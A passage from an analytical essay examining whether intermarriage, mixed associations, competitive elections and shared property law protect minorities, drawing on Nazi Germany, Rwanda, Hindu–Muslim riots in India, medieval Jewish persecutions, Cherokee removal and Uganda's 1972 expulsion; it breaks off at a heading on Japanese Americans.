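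In *Etnisch gemengde huwelijken en sociale cohesie*, Smits defends the idea that intermarriage holds societies together. He found that Montenegrins and Hungarians married Serbs much more often than Muslims, Slovenes and Albanians did. Broadly, the groups that married Serbs least were the ones that came into conflict with them. But Montenegrins may have married Serbs because they already felt close to them, which could explain both the marriages and the peace. Croatia is a difficult case for his theory because so many Croats and Serbs there had married each other.

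### Jews married to non-Jews in Germany

Germany offers the clearest evidence of what intermarriage can do for the person who marries. Jews made up less than 1% of the population in 1933. Marion Kaplan reports in *Between Dignity and Despair* (1998) that by 1927 a quarter of the Jewish men who married, and about a sixth of the Jewish women, were marrying non-Jews. The Nazi government banned new marriages between Jews and non-Jews in 1935. It later murdered at least 160,000 German Jews, most of those who had not emigrated.

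Most Jews married to non-Jews survived. At the end of 1942, the SS statistician Richard Korherr counted about 51,000 Jews left within Germany's pre-1938 borders, nearly 17,000 of them in mixed marriages. By September 1944 only about 13,000 registered Jews remained, and Nathan Stoltzfus reports in *Resistance of the Heart* (1996) that all but about 200 were in mixed marriages. Over those twenty-one months, the number of intermarried Jews fell by less than a quarter, while the number of other registered Jews fell by more than 99%. A few thousand more Jews were alive in hiding.

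The Nazi government spared intermarried Jews mainly because it was wary of their non-Jewish relatives. It could not deport a man without his non-Jewish wife knowing, and she had parents, friends and perhaps brothers in the army whose morale mattered in wartime. From the end of 1938 officials treated some couples as "privileged", especially those whose children were not being brought up as Jews. Other intermarried Jews faced more restrictions but also escaped deportation for most of the war. A Jew whose non-Jewish partner died or filed for divorce usually lost this protection.

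Early in 1943 the Gestapo arrested Berlin's remaining Jewish workers and held nearly 2,000 people, mostly men with non-Jewish wives, in a building on Rosenstrasse. Their wives gathered in the street day after day to demand their release, and within about two weeks the Gestapo had let almost all of them go. Stoltzfus credits the protest, but another historian, Wolf Gruner, argues that the Gestapo had not planned to deport these men at that point. Either way, the men were in a separate category because of whom they had married.

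A Jewish husband's exemption from deportation did not protect his parents or his unmarried sister. Intermarriage also gave few Germans a personal reason to object to the deportations. Germany had about 35,000 mixed couples in 1933. If each had ten close non-Jewish relatives, that would make 350,000 people in a country of 65 million, or roughly one in 190.

A government can also accommodate such ties by making exceptions. The Nazi government deported Jews who had nobody to protest for them, but not those whose removal would have upset other Germans. This may have made the wider campaign easier, because the people with the most reason to protest had something to lose. The exceptions were also temporary. Early in 1945 the authorities began ordering intermarried Jews to the Theresienstadt ghetto, and most of them survived because the war ended.

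### A mob and a campaign

Living side by side can hinder a mob. Neighbours can warn a family, hide it, stand in the doorway or call the police. Attackers who set fire to a house on a mixed street may also burn down a neighbouring house that belongs to their own side. A mob also tends to go home after a night or two, so a family may only need to hide until morning.

An organised campaign can weaken each of these protections. Its leaders can bring in men who know nobody on the street, as Rwanda's government did when it moved to Taba's region with about a thousand militiamen. They can replace or threaten the mayor, and punish people who hide their neighbours. They can also use what neighbours know. Even before Akayesu changed sides, a few residents of Taba were helping outside attackers find Tutsi homes.

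A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that k neighbours know where a family lives. Each would hide the family with probability h, would inform on it with probability i, and otherwise would do nothing. The family survives if at least one neighbour helps and none informs. If neighbours decide independently, the chance of this is

(1 − i)ᵏ − (1 − i − h)ᵏ.

The table sets h at 10%.

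| Chance that each neighbour informs (i) | Family with 5 such neighbours | Family with 20 such neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 88% |
| 1% | 39% | 72% |
| 5% | 33% | 32% |
| 20% | 16% | 1% |

When no neighbours inform, the family with more neighbours is more than twice as likely to survive, because it needs only one helper. When 5% inform, this advantage disappears. When 20% inform, having many neighbours is almost certainly fatal, because one informer can give the family away, even though the neighbours are as willing to help in the bottom row as in the top one. A campaign can therefore make a well-connected family less safe than an isolated one by frightening or rewarding a small minority of the people who know it.

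Real neighbours don't decide independently, and a respected priest or mayor may keep a whole village from informing. This is one reason extremists put so much pressure on local leaders like Akayesu. A government with good records may not need informers except to find people in hiding. German Jews had to register with the authorities, and Rwandan identity cards stated the holder's ethnic group, so a militiaman at a roadblock could pick out a Tutsi he had never met.

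## Do shared associations, elections and states prevent violence?

Shared institutions might protect a minority better than individual neighbours can, because they let many people act together. A union can speak for thousands of members, and a government can send police. A neighbour who hides a family usually acts alone, so an organised campaign can frighten such households one at a time.

### Clubs and unions in Indian cities

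The political scientist Ashutosh Varshney looked for this kind of protection in India in *Ethnic Conflict and Civil Society* (2001). He and Steven Wilkinson built a record of Hindu–Muslim riots from 1950 to 1995, mainly from the *Times of India*. By their count, the riots killed 7,173 people. Villages, where most Indians lived, accounted for only 3.6% of the deaths. Eight cities with about 5% of India's population accounted for 45.5%, so a resident of one of them was about sixteen times as likely to die in a riot as someone living elsewhere. Bombay and Ahmedabad together had 31% of the deaths.

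Varshney compared three of these eight cities with peaceful ones that had similar proportions of Hindus and Muslims. He paired Aligarh with Calicut, Hyderabad with Lucknow, and Ahmedabad with Surat.

Aligarh and Calicut are both 36–38% Muslim. Tension rose in both cities between 1989 and 1992, when Hindu nationalists campaigned to destroy a mosque at Ayodhya. In Calicut, rumours spread that pigs had been thrown into mosques and that Muslims had attacked a famous temple. Committees of Hindus and Muslims worked with the local administration and the newspapers to discredit the rumours, and no riot followed. In Aligarh, two of the largest Hindi newspapers falsely reported that Muslim hospital staff were murdering Hindu patients. Gangs then dragged Muslims off a train and killed them, and nearly seventy people died in several days of violence.

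Varshney's surveys, which covered 100 to 140 households in each city, found much more everyday contact in Calicut.

| Hindus and Muslims who say that they | Calicut | Aligarh |
|---|---|---|
| Often eat together | 83% | 54% |
| Let their children play together | 90% | 42% |
| Visit each other's homes | 84% | 60% |

Varshney thinks joint organisations, such as unions, business associations and sports clubs, protect a city better than everyday contact does. Older residents of Aligarh remembered far more mixed neighbourhoods in the 1930s and 1940s. When politicians began using thugs to spread violence, friendship between neighbours could not prevent it or keep families from moving to streets where everyone shared their religion.

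City size is one reason associations matter. Connecting every pair among N people takes N(N − 1)/2 links. A village of 200 people needs 19,900, and villagers can manage a good share of them. Calicut, with about 700,000 people, needs roughly 245 billion. An association reduces the number of links needed because a few officers who trust each other can speak for thousands of members who have never met.

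Joint organisations also give people something to lose from violence. In 1995, eleven of Calicut's twenty-six registered trade associations had officers from more than one religion. The city's porters, about 60% Hindu and 40% Muslim, mostly belonged to mixed unions. The local leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the main Hindu nationalist party, told Varshney that setting Hindus against Muslims would win the party votes, but he thought it unwise to start trouble because voters might punish the party for breaking the peace. Aligarh had hardly any working unions, and its traders' association had split in the 1980s over whether to back a political party.

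Riots can also destroy mixed clubs, so the clubs might be a result of peace rather than its cause. Varshney answers with the case of Surat. After a crowd demolished the Ayodhya mosque in December 1992, rioters killed 192 people in Surat, all in the shantytowns. The old city, where Hindus and Muslims belonged to the same business associations, had looting and arson but no deaths. Both areas had the same local government, but the shantytowns also had many recent migrants who worked very long hours and knew few people. According to *Art Of Living, Together*, Outlook India's review of Varshney's book, the mixed textile union and the Congress party in Ahmedabad declined before the worst violence there.

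However, Calicut may have acquired mixed associations partly because its Hindus and Muslims already got on. According to Varshney's history of these organisations, Gandhi's followers founded many of them from the 1920s onwards, and found it easier to bring Hindus and Muslims together in towns where local politics already centred on something other than religion, such as caste.

The Indian evidence is also less encouraging for a minority whose work nobody needs. Varshney stresses that business associations survive because they serve their members' interests, not because of warm feelings. People without a trade would have no place in a traders' association or a porters' union. They could still join a film club, but its other members would lose much less from a split than traders or porters would.

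### Clubs in Germany before Hitler

Germany in the 1920s had many clubs, and they helped the Nazi Party grow. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) used old city directories to count 22,127 clubs in 229 towns, and compared them with a sample of Nazi membership cards. Towns with more clubs per person than the median had 27% more people join the party between 1925 and January 1933. With town size, religion and the share of manual workers held constant, people joined at least 15% faster in a town one standard deviation higher in club density.

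Club members recruited one another into the Nazi party. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg who belonged to two gymnastics clubs, joined the party in 1929 and used his position in the clubs to win over many others. Much of Germany's club life dated from the liberal movement around 1848, which makes it less likely that clubs and Nazi recruitment were linked because Nazi sympathisers founded more clubs. Towns with more active gymnasts and singers in the 1860s still had more clubs in the 1920s and more Nazi recruits. Towns that had massacred Jews during the Black Death did not have noticeably more clubs than towns that had not.

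Satyanath and colleagues found that both exclusive clubs and "bridging" ones that anyone could join, such as chess clubs, predicted faster Nazi recruitment in Germany. But a club open to all classes need not have many Jewish members. Jews were 0.8% of the population in these towns, so a club of 100 people that mirrored its town would have had one Jewish member or none. A similar club in Calicut would have had about 37 Muslims, and expelling them would have meant losing over a third of its members and subscriptions. A German club could expel its Jews and lose almost none of either. Germany's national gymnasts' association decided to expel its Jewish members in the spring of 1933.

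The link between club density and Nazi Party entry also varied with the stability of state government. In states with unstable governments, towns with club density one standard deviation higher had Nazi Party entry 0.44 standard deviations higher. There was no link in stable states outside Prussia, and the link in Prussia was small and statistically insignificant. Prussia's government, a coalition of democratic parties for most of the period, cracked down on paramilitary groups and stopped Hitler from speaking there for long stretches. These comparisons cover only about fifty towns in each of the two groups outside Prussia, and they measure party membership, not attacks on Jews. Prussia's resistance also depended on national politics, and ended when the national government removed the Prussian government in July 1932.

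### When a government needs minority votes

Wilkinson used the same record of Indian riots but concluded that state governments matter more than clubs. India's states control the police, and Wilkinson (2005), in *Communal Riots in India*, argues that even badly run states can stop a riot when ministers order it, so whether a riot is stopped depends mainly on whether ministers want to stop it.

He thinks elections give politicians opposite incentives at the two levels. Town elections are usually between two parties. A party led by upper-caste Hindus may face one that Muslims support, and the remaining Hindus decide the result. Many of them are poor and might vote for a party that promises redistribution. Anti-Muslim violence can lead them to vote as Hindus instead.

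State elections usually involve more parties, which can make Muslims valuable as swing voters. Suppose a minority has 10% of the vote. If the governing party beats its only rival by 56% to 44% without any minority votes, it can let a riot happen and still win. Suppose instead that four parties have 34%, 27%, 22% and 17%, and the minority supports the third. If the minority moved to the second party, that party would have 37% and overtake the leader. The leading party therefore has good reason to stop a riot that might unite the minority against it, and it may also want minority-backed parties as coalition partners.

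Political scientists measure this with the *effective number of parties*, which is one divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. The number is about 2 in the first example and 3.8 in the second. In 2002 the average for India's fifteen major states was 4.4. Gujarat was one of only three states below 3, and riots there that year killed more than 1,000 people, mostly Muslims. *The Electoral Incentives for Hindu-Muslim Violence* (Wilkinson 2009) uses data on fourteen states from 1961 to 1995 and finds significantly fewer riots where votes were spread among more parties.

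Wilkinson's finding complicates Varshney's comparison of Aligarh with Calicut. *Democracy and Ethnic Violence* (Wilkinson 2004) lists Kerala, Calicut's state, among the places where governments protect minorities to hold coalitions together. Calicut therefore had both mixed clubs and a state government with a reason to keep the peace. But Lucknow and Aligarh are both in Uttar Pradesh, and Surat and Ahmedabad are both in Gujarat, so state politics can't explain why one city in each pair was so much more violent.

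Varshney objected that many deadly riots took place under the Congress party, which relied on Muslim votes. Wilkinson replied that his theory was about incentives, not any one party. Congress governments had failed to prevent some of India's worst riots, and he found no robust link between Congress rule and the level of violence.

A later study, *Do Parties Matter for Ethnic Violence* (Nellis, Weaver and Rosenzweig 2016), found that narrow Congress wins in individual constituencies reduced rioting. It compared constituencies that Congress narrowly won between 1962 and 2000 with ones it narrowly lost. The winner of a very close race is almost a matter of luck, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. If Congress had lost every close race, India would have had 1,114 riots instead of 998, with 46% more casualties, according to The Quint's *India would have seen more communal violence Congress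 lost MLA seats*. The effect was the same whether or not Congress led the state government, which fits poorly with Wilkinson's emphasis on state ministers. But SabrangIndia's *Had Congress Lost Closely-Fought MLA Seats (1960-2000), India Would've Seen 11% More* reports that the effect was stronger where more Muslims lived, which supports his view that politicians protect the people whose votes they need.

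*Unfinished Business*, Jha's study of Gujarat, found that towns with close votes in the previous state election had more riots, but that this effect was weaker in towns that had been medieval ports, where Hindus and Muslims had once depended on each other's trade. Useful work and its legacy may therefore limit what a politician can gain from a riot.

Economic equality between groups does not necessarily remove politicians' motive to provoke violence. Bulutgil and Prasad (2022) argue in *Inequality, elections, and communal riots in India* that people think less about ethnicity when Hindus and Muslims are about equally well off, or when each group has large gaps between rich and poor. Nationalist politicians then have more reason to provoke riots, because violence reminds voters which group they belong to.

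In Indonesia, riots between 1990 and 2005 were most likely in ethnically divided districts where the first democratic election was uncompetitive, according to PoliSciData's *Low electoral competition sparks ethnic riots in Indonesia's early democracy*. The risk fell when competition increased or the opposition won. Elections seem to protect people better when they might change who governs.

Indian Muslims have kept the vote, but it now gives them less protection. The BJP has led the national government since 2014, although Muslims, about 14% of the population, rarely vote for it. Jaffrelot (2026) writes in *Hindu-Muslim violence is changing* that politicians used riots until recently to polarise voters and help the BJP win, and that pogroms, lynchings and the bulldozing of property have replaced riots now that the party is in office. Allie (2025), in *India's New Minority Politics*, describes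 Muslims as facing open exclusion by the BJP and "strategic silence" from the opposition. Muslims' formal rights to vote and go to court have changed much less than their ability to decide who wins elections, so their loss of protection is what the view that power protects would predict.

### Party loyalties in eastern Poland

In 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union and took over eastern Poland, which Soviet forces had occupied since 1939. In some towns and villages, Poles or Ukrainians attacked and murdered their Jewish neighbours. *Intimate Violence* (Kopstein and Wittenberg, 2018) counts pogroms in 219 localities, or 9% of those where Jews and non-Jews lived together, and examines why they happened in these places and not in others.

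Hatred of Jews can't by itself explain why some Polish and Ukrainian communities had pogroms and others didn't, because it was common in most of them either way, according to The Monkey Cage's *Nazi guards weren't the only ones killing Jews during the Holocaust* (2018). Kopstein and Wittenberg had already tested a political explanation in *Deadly Communities* (2010). For the book, they combined Polish censuses with local results from the 1922 and 1928 elections, in which twenty-two parties took part, according to Reviews in History.

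Kopstein and Wittenberg found that pogroms were more likely where Jews and their neighbours had supported opposing political camps, and especially where many Jews had backed Zionist parties. These parties demanded national rights for Jews within Poland as well as a homeland in Palestine. They conclude that the attackers wanted to preserve Polish or Ukrainian dominance and saw politically organised Jews as a threat to it.

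The votes came at least thirteen years before the pogroms, so the violence can't have caused them. But their neighbours' existing hostility may have led Jews to turn to Zionism and also led to the killing. A separate party is not always dangerous. In Calicut, most Muslim workers voted for the Muslim League in state elections but joined the same unions as Hindus.

By the end of the war, German forces and their local helpers had murdered almost all the Jews of eastern Poland, including those in places where no pogrom had taken place.

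### Rulers, bad harvests and the persecution of Jews

European history also shows how protection changed as states grew stronger. In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* (2017), Robert Warren Anderson, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama studied 1,366 expulsions of Jews and attacks on them in 936 cities between 1100 and 1800 to see whether persecution became more likely after cold growing seasons, which ruined harvests.

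A Jewish community faced about a 2% chance of persecution in an ordinary five-year period, and weather one standard deviation colder than usual raised this by around one percentage point. Over a century, a 2% risk every five years adds up to about 33%, and a 3% risk to 46%.

The link between cold weather and persecution was strongest where soil was poor and states were weak. Medieval rulers commonly protected Jews in return for heavy taxes. When food ran short, a weak ruler who feared a revolt might decide that this income was no longer worth the trouble, and either let a mob attack the Jews or expel them himself. The link faded after about 1600. Anderson and colleagues suggest this was because stronger governments could keep order in bad years and better markets brought in grain from places with better harvests.

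Another possible reason for the change is that the Jewish communities that remained after 1600 may have lived mostly under rulers who were unusually willing to have them. England had expelled its Jews in 1290, France had done so for the last time in 1394, and Spain followed in 1492. Large massacres also continued after 1600. Cossack rebels and their allies killed many thousands of Jews in Ukraine from 1648. The expulsions from England and Spain also show that a monarchy strong enough to protect Jews from mobs could remove them from a whole kingdom by decree.

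Protection was weaker where several authorities shared it. In *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms* (2018), Theresa Finley and Koyama compared Jewish communities during the Black Death of 1348–50 in the Holy Roman Empire, which comprised hundreds of territories in central Europe. Plague deaths and the demand for Jewish loans affected the violence, and so did the type of authority. Communities under bishops, archbishops or self-governing imperial cities suffered more intense pogroms than those under the emperor or secular princes.

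Finley and Koyama attribute this to competition over the income from Jewish moneylending. Suppose a community pays 100 a year in taxes and defending it would cost 40. A ruler who collects the whole 100 will pay for the defence. If five authorities collect 20 each, none will pay for the defence alone, and each may prefer to seize what it can before the others do. In 1349 the future emperor Charles IV promised a nobleman his choice of three Jewish houses in Nuremberg if there was a pogrom there. Later that year a mob killed more than 500 of the city's Jews.

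A minority that relied on a single protector could lose its protection when he died. Regensburg's citizens had long wanted to expel the city's Jews, but the emperor Maximilian I prevented it. He died in January 1519, and the city expelled its Jews the following month, before the empire had chosen his successor.

### What forecasters look at

Researchers who forecast genocide work with whole countries, and they look mainly at governments and conflict. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), the political scientist Barbara Harff studied 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, a government or its rivals went on to commit genocide or *politicide*, the mass killing of people for their political loyalties. Six factors best separated those 35 from the rest:

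- severe political upheaval
- an earlier genocide or politicide in the same country
- rulers whose ideology excluded some groups from society
- an autocratic government
- rulers drawn mainly from an ethnic minority
- little trade with other countries.

Harff's model classified 74% of the episodes correctly. Always predicting no genocide would have been correct 72% of the time but would have missed all 35 genocides, so the model is useful only because it identifies many of them. Harff also tested the model on the same episodes she had used to build it, which usually overstates accuracy.

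The Early Warning Project's latest assessment, from December 2025, uses more than thirty variables, including a country's population and region, changes in its income, restrictions on parties and candidates, freedom of movement, deaths in battle and past mass killings. In tests on earlier years, about two out of three countries that suffered a new mass killing had been among the thirty with the highest estimated risk. Thirty countries picked at random would include 18% of the cases. New mass killings are so rare, however, that almost all of the thirty highest-risk countries are false alarms in any given year.

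Neither model includes integration. The Early Warning Project has used ethnic diversity, but that does not measure integration. Nobody has yearly figures on mixed unions, mixed streets or intermarriage for 168 countries, so forecasters could not easily test whether integration matters. The models also leave out a minority's economic usefulness, although Esteban, Morelli and Rohner's findings on oil and unproductive labour suggest that including it might improve the forecasts. The absence of integration from the models is therefore weak evidence about whether it protects people, but its supporters can't cite the best-known forecasts as support.

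### Police who can stop a mob

Several factors in these models concern whether a government is able and willing to kill, while researchers who study riots mostly ask whether a government will stop other people from killing. The Indian ministers Wilkinson studied could end a riot because the police obeyed them, but a government with obedient police can also organise killings that no mob could carry out. Varshney accepts that his own theory covers riots but not a state that uses its army to incite pogroms.

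Hindu–Muslim riots killed 7,173 people in India over forty-six years, by Varshney and Wilkinson's count. Rwanda has about one hundredth of India's population, but even by the lowest estimate the genocide there killed about 5,000 Tutsi a day for over three months, passing the Indian total in less than two days. Rwanda's government relied on officials and soldiers who followed orders, and a government that wanted to protect Tutsi from a mob would have needed much the same people.

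## Can a majority seize one group's property and keep its own safe?

A government with obedient police can also empty a group's bank accounts and sell its houses. On the shared-law view, it will hold back because taking one group's property would frighten every other owner. If a majority took a minority's land or businesses and then went on saving, lending and building as before, that would be evidence against this view.

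Seizures can harm the majority in two ways. The country loses the victims' skills, such as running a bank or importing cloth, and other owners may become afraid and invest less. Only that fear would protect a dispensable group, since nobody would miss its work. Good evidence shows that driving out skilled people hurts the economy, but the evidence that robbing one clearly marked group frightens other owners is much thinner.

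Fear of this kind should lower the value of every farm and share in the country, by about 9% at the 5% discount rate and 0.5% yearly risk used earlier to illustrate Assadi's argument. Lost skills, by contrast, would mainly hurt the businesses that had employed the victims.

The historical record is biased against Assadi in one respect. Governments that considered a seizure but dropped it for fear of a panic left little evidence of it, so historians mostly study seizures that went ahead.

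### Treaties with Native American nations

The United States at first bought Native land because fighting for it cost too much. A 1790 law made land purchases from Native nations valid only as part of a public treaty with the federal government. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war on behalf of a few illegal settlers would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth.

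Spirling (2012), in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, digitised almost 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911 and used software to compare their wording. He placed each one on a scale from mild to harsh, using some well-known examples as a guide. In 1871 Congress ended the president's power to make treaties with tribes, which gave the House of Representatives a say in later agreements. Spirling found little sign that this institutional change altered the terms. They had turned harsher about fifty years earlier, in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. In his summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), he concluded that particular institutions make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power.

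The demand for cotton land was also rising in the 1820s, so power may not be the whole explanation. The scale also measures what agreements said, which could differ greatly from what happened. In 1851 federal officials signed eighteen treaties in which more than 100 Native nations in California gave up about 66.5 million acres and were to keep about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without compensation.

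White owners' rights grew stronger in the same period, once in the same judgment that weakened Native rights. In 1795 Georgia's legislators, many of whom had taken bribes, sold some 35 million acres to speculators, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not take the land back from people who had since bought it. This was the first time the court struck down a state law as unconstitutional. Native nations still lived on much of that land, but the court held that Georgia could sell it, subject to their title.

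### The Cherokee

The Cherokee adopted many institutions that Americans respected. They wrote a constitution modelled on the United States Constitution, started a newspaper, built roads and mills, and sent their children to mission schools. According to Wishart's *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal* (1995), most Cherokee households grew more food than they needed. But *Cherokee Removal* argues that white settlers became more determined to remove the Cherokee because they now looked likely to stay for good. Prospectors then found gold on Cherokee land in Georgia in 1829.

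Georgia declared its own laws in force in Cherokee territory, barred Cherokees from testifying against white people, and held a lottery that gave their land to white citizens. It also imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a white missionary, for living among the Cherokee without the state's permission. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until the following January and went on with the lottery, and President Andrew Jackson did not intervene. In 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty that gave up the land for $5 million. Most of the nation rejected it, but in 1838 the army marched them to what is now Oklahoma.

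The removals of the 1830s forced about 80,000 people from several Native nations across the Mississippi. Claudio Saunt showed in *Financing Dispossession* (2019) that bankers in the north-eastern states and abroad helped pay for the removals through land companies and bonds. Their investment suggests that the seizures did not frighten other property owners. Saunt said in an interview with Lee that these investors never commented on the morality of what they were doing. American cotton output grew about fivefold between 1830 and 1860, much of it on land that Native nations had recently lost.

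Some of the investors did lose their money. In 1842 Mississippi refused to repay $5 million of bonds, and Pennsylvania stopped paying its creditors. A slump explains both defaults better than a habit of seizing property does, because cotton prices had collapsed by then and Pennsylvania had no part in the southern removals.

Guive Assadi regards Cherokee removal as a damaging mistake. Jefferson had encouraged Native people to give up hunting for modern farming, expecting that they would then need so much less land that the United States could take most of theirs without harming them. In Assadi's account, Jackson abandoned this policy because of racism and because the government had too few police to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. Other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers, which made the Indian Wars worse.

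Policing of treaty land was weak. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how soldiers under General Josiah Harmar evicted settlers, only for more to arrive. But the government found soldiers more easily when the people they evicted could not vote. In 1838 it found about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen to remove the Cherokee. Settlers could vote, and in 1841 Congress gave squatters on public land the first right to buy it.

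The contrast between Jefferson and Jackson is also weaker than Assadi suggests. Treaty terms had been getting harsher for several years before Jackson became president in 1829. In an 1803 letter, Jefferson himself proposed letting influential Native people run up debts at government trading posts so that they would have to sell land to pay. He also wrote that if any tribe went to war, the United States could seize all its land and drive it across the Mississippi.

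Assadi's claim about cost has better support. Gregg and Wishart (2012), in *The price of Cherokee removal*, estimated that American taxpayers bore roughly 44% of the social costs of removal. The Cherokee's largest loss was land they were never paid for, and as a share of a year's output, removal cost them more than any major war has cost Americans. But most of those taxpayers were not the Georgians who won farms in the lottery. Removing the Seminoles from Florida cost even more, over $30 million, because they fought for seven years. These costs came from moving and fighting people, so they don't show that white owners became less confident that their own farms were safe.

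Assadi could reply that Native nations had their own governments, so their fate is little evidence of what happens to a minority living under the same law as the majority. This objection is fair for most of the nations but weaker for the Cherokee, who traded in American markets and took their case to the U.S. Supreme Court, although few of them were citizens.

### Land and labour

In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), the historian Patrick Wolfe argued that the United States applied different racial rules to its two largest subject peoples because white Americans wanted Native people's land and Black people's labour. Slave owners gained from every child who counted as Black, so a single Black ancestor was enough to make someone Black. Every person who counted as Native had a possible claim to land, so the children of intermarriage were classed as less Native.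 Under a rule that required one Native grandparent, for instance, a person with exactly one would qualify, but that person's children with a white spouse would not.

Wolfe's contrast suggests that a group is in most danger when others want what it owns and have no use for its work. He also thought that a people valued for its labour could lose that protection once settler societies no longer needed the work. Those societies could then fall back on methods they had used against Native people, such as confinement to separate districts.

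His distinction helps explain two of Assadi's other cases. Assadi points out that the British did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal families kept their lands until 1948. But the British there never numbered more than a few hundred thousand among some 300 million people, and they relied on Indians to pay taxes and fill most of the army. The British would have ruined their own source of income by confiscating everyone's property.

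In India, seizures also did spread fear in one case. In the 1840s and 1850s the East India Company annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and in 1856 it took Awadh from a ruler it accused of misgovernment. Resentment of these annexations helped cause the rebellion of 1857. The next year Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights, and Britain largely stopped annexing their states. This is how Assadi's mechanism should work, but the people who became afraid were Indian rulers and landowners, who resembled the victims and could raise troops, while British merchants in Calcutta had no reason to think the Company would seize their property.

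In Tasmania, colonists wanted the land and had little use for the islanders' work. Assadi argues that the islanders were destroyed partly because they had no authorities the British could negotiate with. Henry Reynolds disputed this in *Fate of a Free People* (1995), arguing that the survivors stopped fighting in the early 1830s in return for promises that the colonial government then broke. The government sent about 200 of them to Flinders Island, where most died, although Aboriginal Tasmanians have many descendants today. The colony's wool exports grew quickly in the same years, and there is no sign that settlers doubted their own land titles.

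### Jewish managers and owners in Germany

German Jews had lived under the same law as their neighbours since 1871, so their case is a closer test. After the Nazis took power in 1933, companies began dismissing Jewish managers, and non-Jews bought up Jewish firms, often for far less than they were worth. In November 1938 a decree shut Jews out of business altogether.

*Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) measures how losing Jewish managers affected companies listed on the Berlin stock exchange. It compares companies that had employed Jewish managers with those that had not, before and after 1933. Jews were 0.8% of the population but held 15.8% of senior posts at the 655 companies studied in 1932, and almost none by 1938.

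| Company | Share price |
|---|---|
| Average company with Jewish managers in 1932 | About 10% lower relative to the others, and still lower in 1943 |
| Company whose Jewish managers were a small part of its educated, experienced and well-connected managers | No clear change |
| Company that the public thought of as Jewish | Fell after 1935, recovered by 1943 once non-Jews had taken over |

The average affected company lost 22% of its managers. Its dividends fell by about 7.5%, and its return on assets fell by 4.1 percentage points. The damage was just as clear among companies that the Nazi government favoured, so official hostility towards the companies can't explain it. Losing these managers reduced the total value of listed companies by about 1.8% of German national product. The loss to the whole economy was larger, because Jews also lost jobs in smaller firms, hospitals and universities.

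This is strong evidence that losing skilled people is costly. But it also suggests that a dispensable group would not be protected, because companies that could easily replace their Jewish managers suffered no measurable harm. Even the loss of skills, roughly 1 billion marks, was smaller than the wealth available to seize. Jews in Germany and Austria declared about 7 billion marks of net wealth in 1938, after years of forced sales.

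The recovery of "Jewish" companies also suggests that investors did not expect the new owners to lose their property next, although by 1943 the government controlled share trading so tightly that prices were a poor guide to what investors expected. A general fear of seizure is harder to rule out, because comparing companies cannot detect anything that affected them all equally. Huber and colleagues looked for harm to companies without Jewish managers in the same regions and industries, and found negative effects too small to distinguish from zero. German share prices overall rose for most of the 1930s, but Germany was recovering from the Depression and rearming, and prices might have risen more without the seizures.

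Historians disagree about how safe non-Jewish owners felt. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that the government generally respected private industrial property and freedom of contract, even in war-related projects, partly because it believed private ownership made companies more efficient. Hayes (2008), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, replies that owners faced constant threats. The government forced the sale of the Junkers aircraft company in 1933. In 1937 it virtually confiscated the steel industry's iron ore fields, and Hermann Göring threatened resisting executives with prosecution for economic sabotage. A record of a meeting of leading industrialists after another of Göring's threats in October 1938 contains the warning that business "never has been in such danger as today".

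Hayes's evidence shows that non-Jewish owners were afraid, but it doesn't show that the robbery of Jews caused their fear. Göring was threatening companies that failed to produce or export what the government demanded. Their owners could protect themselves by producing more, and many did. In 1941 companies readily invested in a new oil company set up to exploit conquered eastern Europe. Assadi's argument depends on fear reducing investment, but fear can lead owners to invest more when the government punishes only those who don't cooperate.

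Assadi also cites Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor who wrote the famous lines about failing to speak out when the Nazis came for others. Niemöller supported Hitler at first, but turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. The persecution had spread further than he expected, since the civil service law of 1933 applied to anyone with one Jewish grandparent, whatever their religion. The regime went on to murder Roma, disabled people and many others. But most Germans could prove that their grandparents were not Jewish, and few drew Niemöller's conclusion in time to act on it.

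### Uganda, 1972

Idi Amin's expulsion of Uganda's South Asians did far more damage to the economy. Huber and colleagues cite figures showing that Asians were less than 1% of the population but owned 90% of businesses and paid 90% of taxes. Amin gave them ninety days to leave, with $120 each (Meghan Garrity, Good Authority, 2022). Estimates of the number expelled range from just over 50,000 to nearly 80,000. Amin's military allies took most of what the Asians left behind. The policy was very popular, but the poorest Ugandans were no better off, and an economy that had been stable and prosperous collapsed.

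Much of this damage must have come from lost skills, since an army officer who was given a shop did not get the wholesaler's suppliers or knowledge of the trade. But Ugandans also had good reason to fear for their own property. Amin first ordered out only Asians with foreign passports, then extended the order to Asians with Ugandan citizenship, almost 20,000 of whom became stateless. In December 1972 he took over British-owned companies, and over the following years his soldiers robbed and killed a great many Africans.

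Of all these cases, Uganda fits Assadi's warning best, because a ruler who robbed one group soon moved on to others. But we can't tell from this case how much of the damage came from fear. To find out, we would have to compare the trades Asians had worked in to those they had not, as Huber and colleagues did for German companies. Amin was also a violent dictator before he expelled anyone, so Ugandans might have been just as frightened if the Asians had stayed.

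### Japanese Americans, 1942

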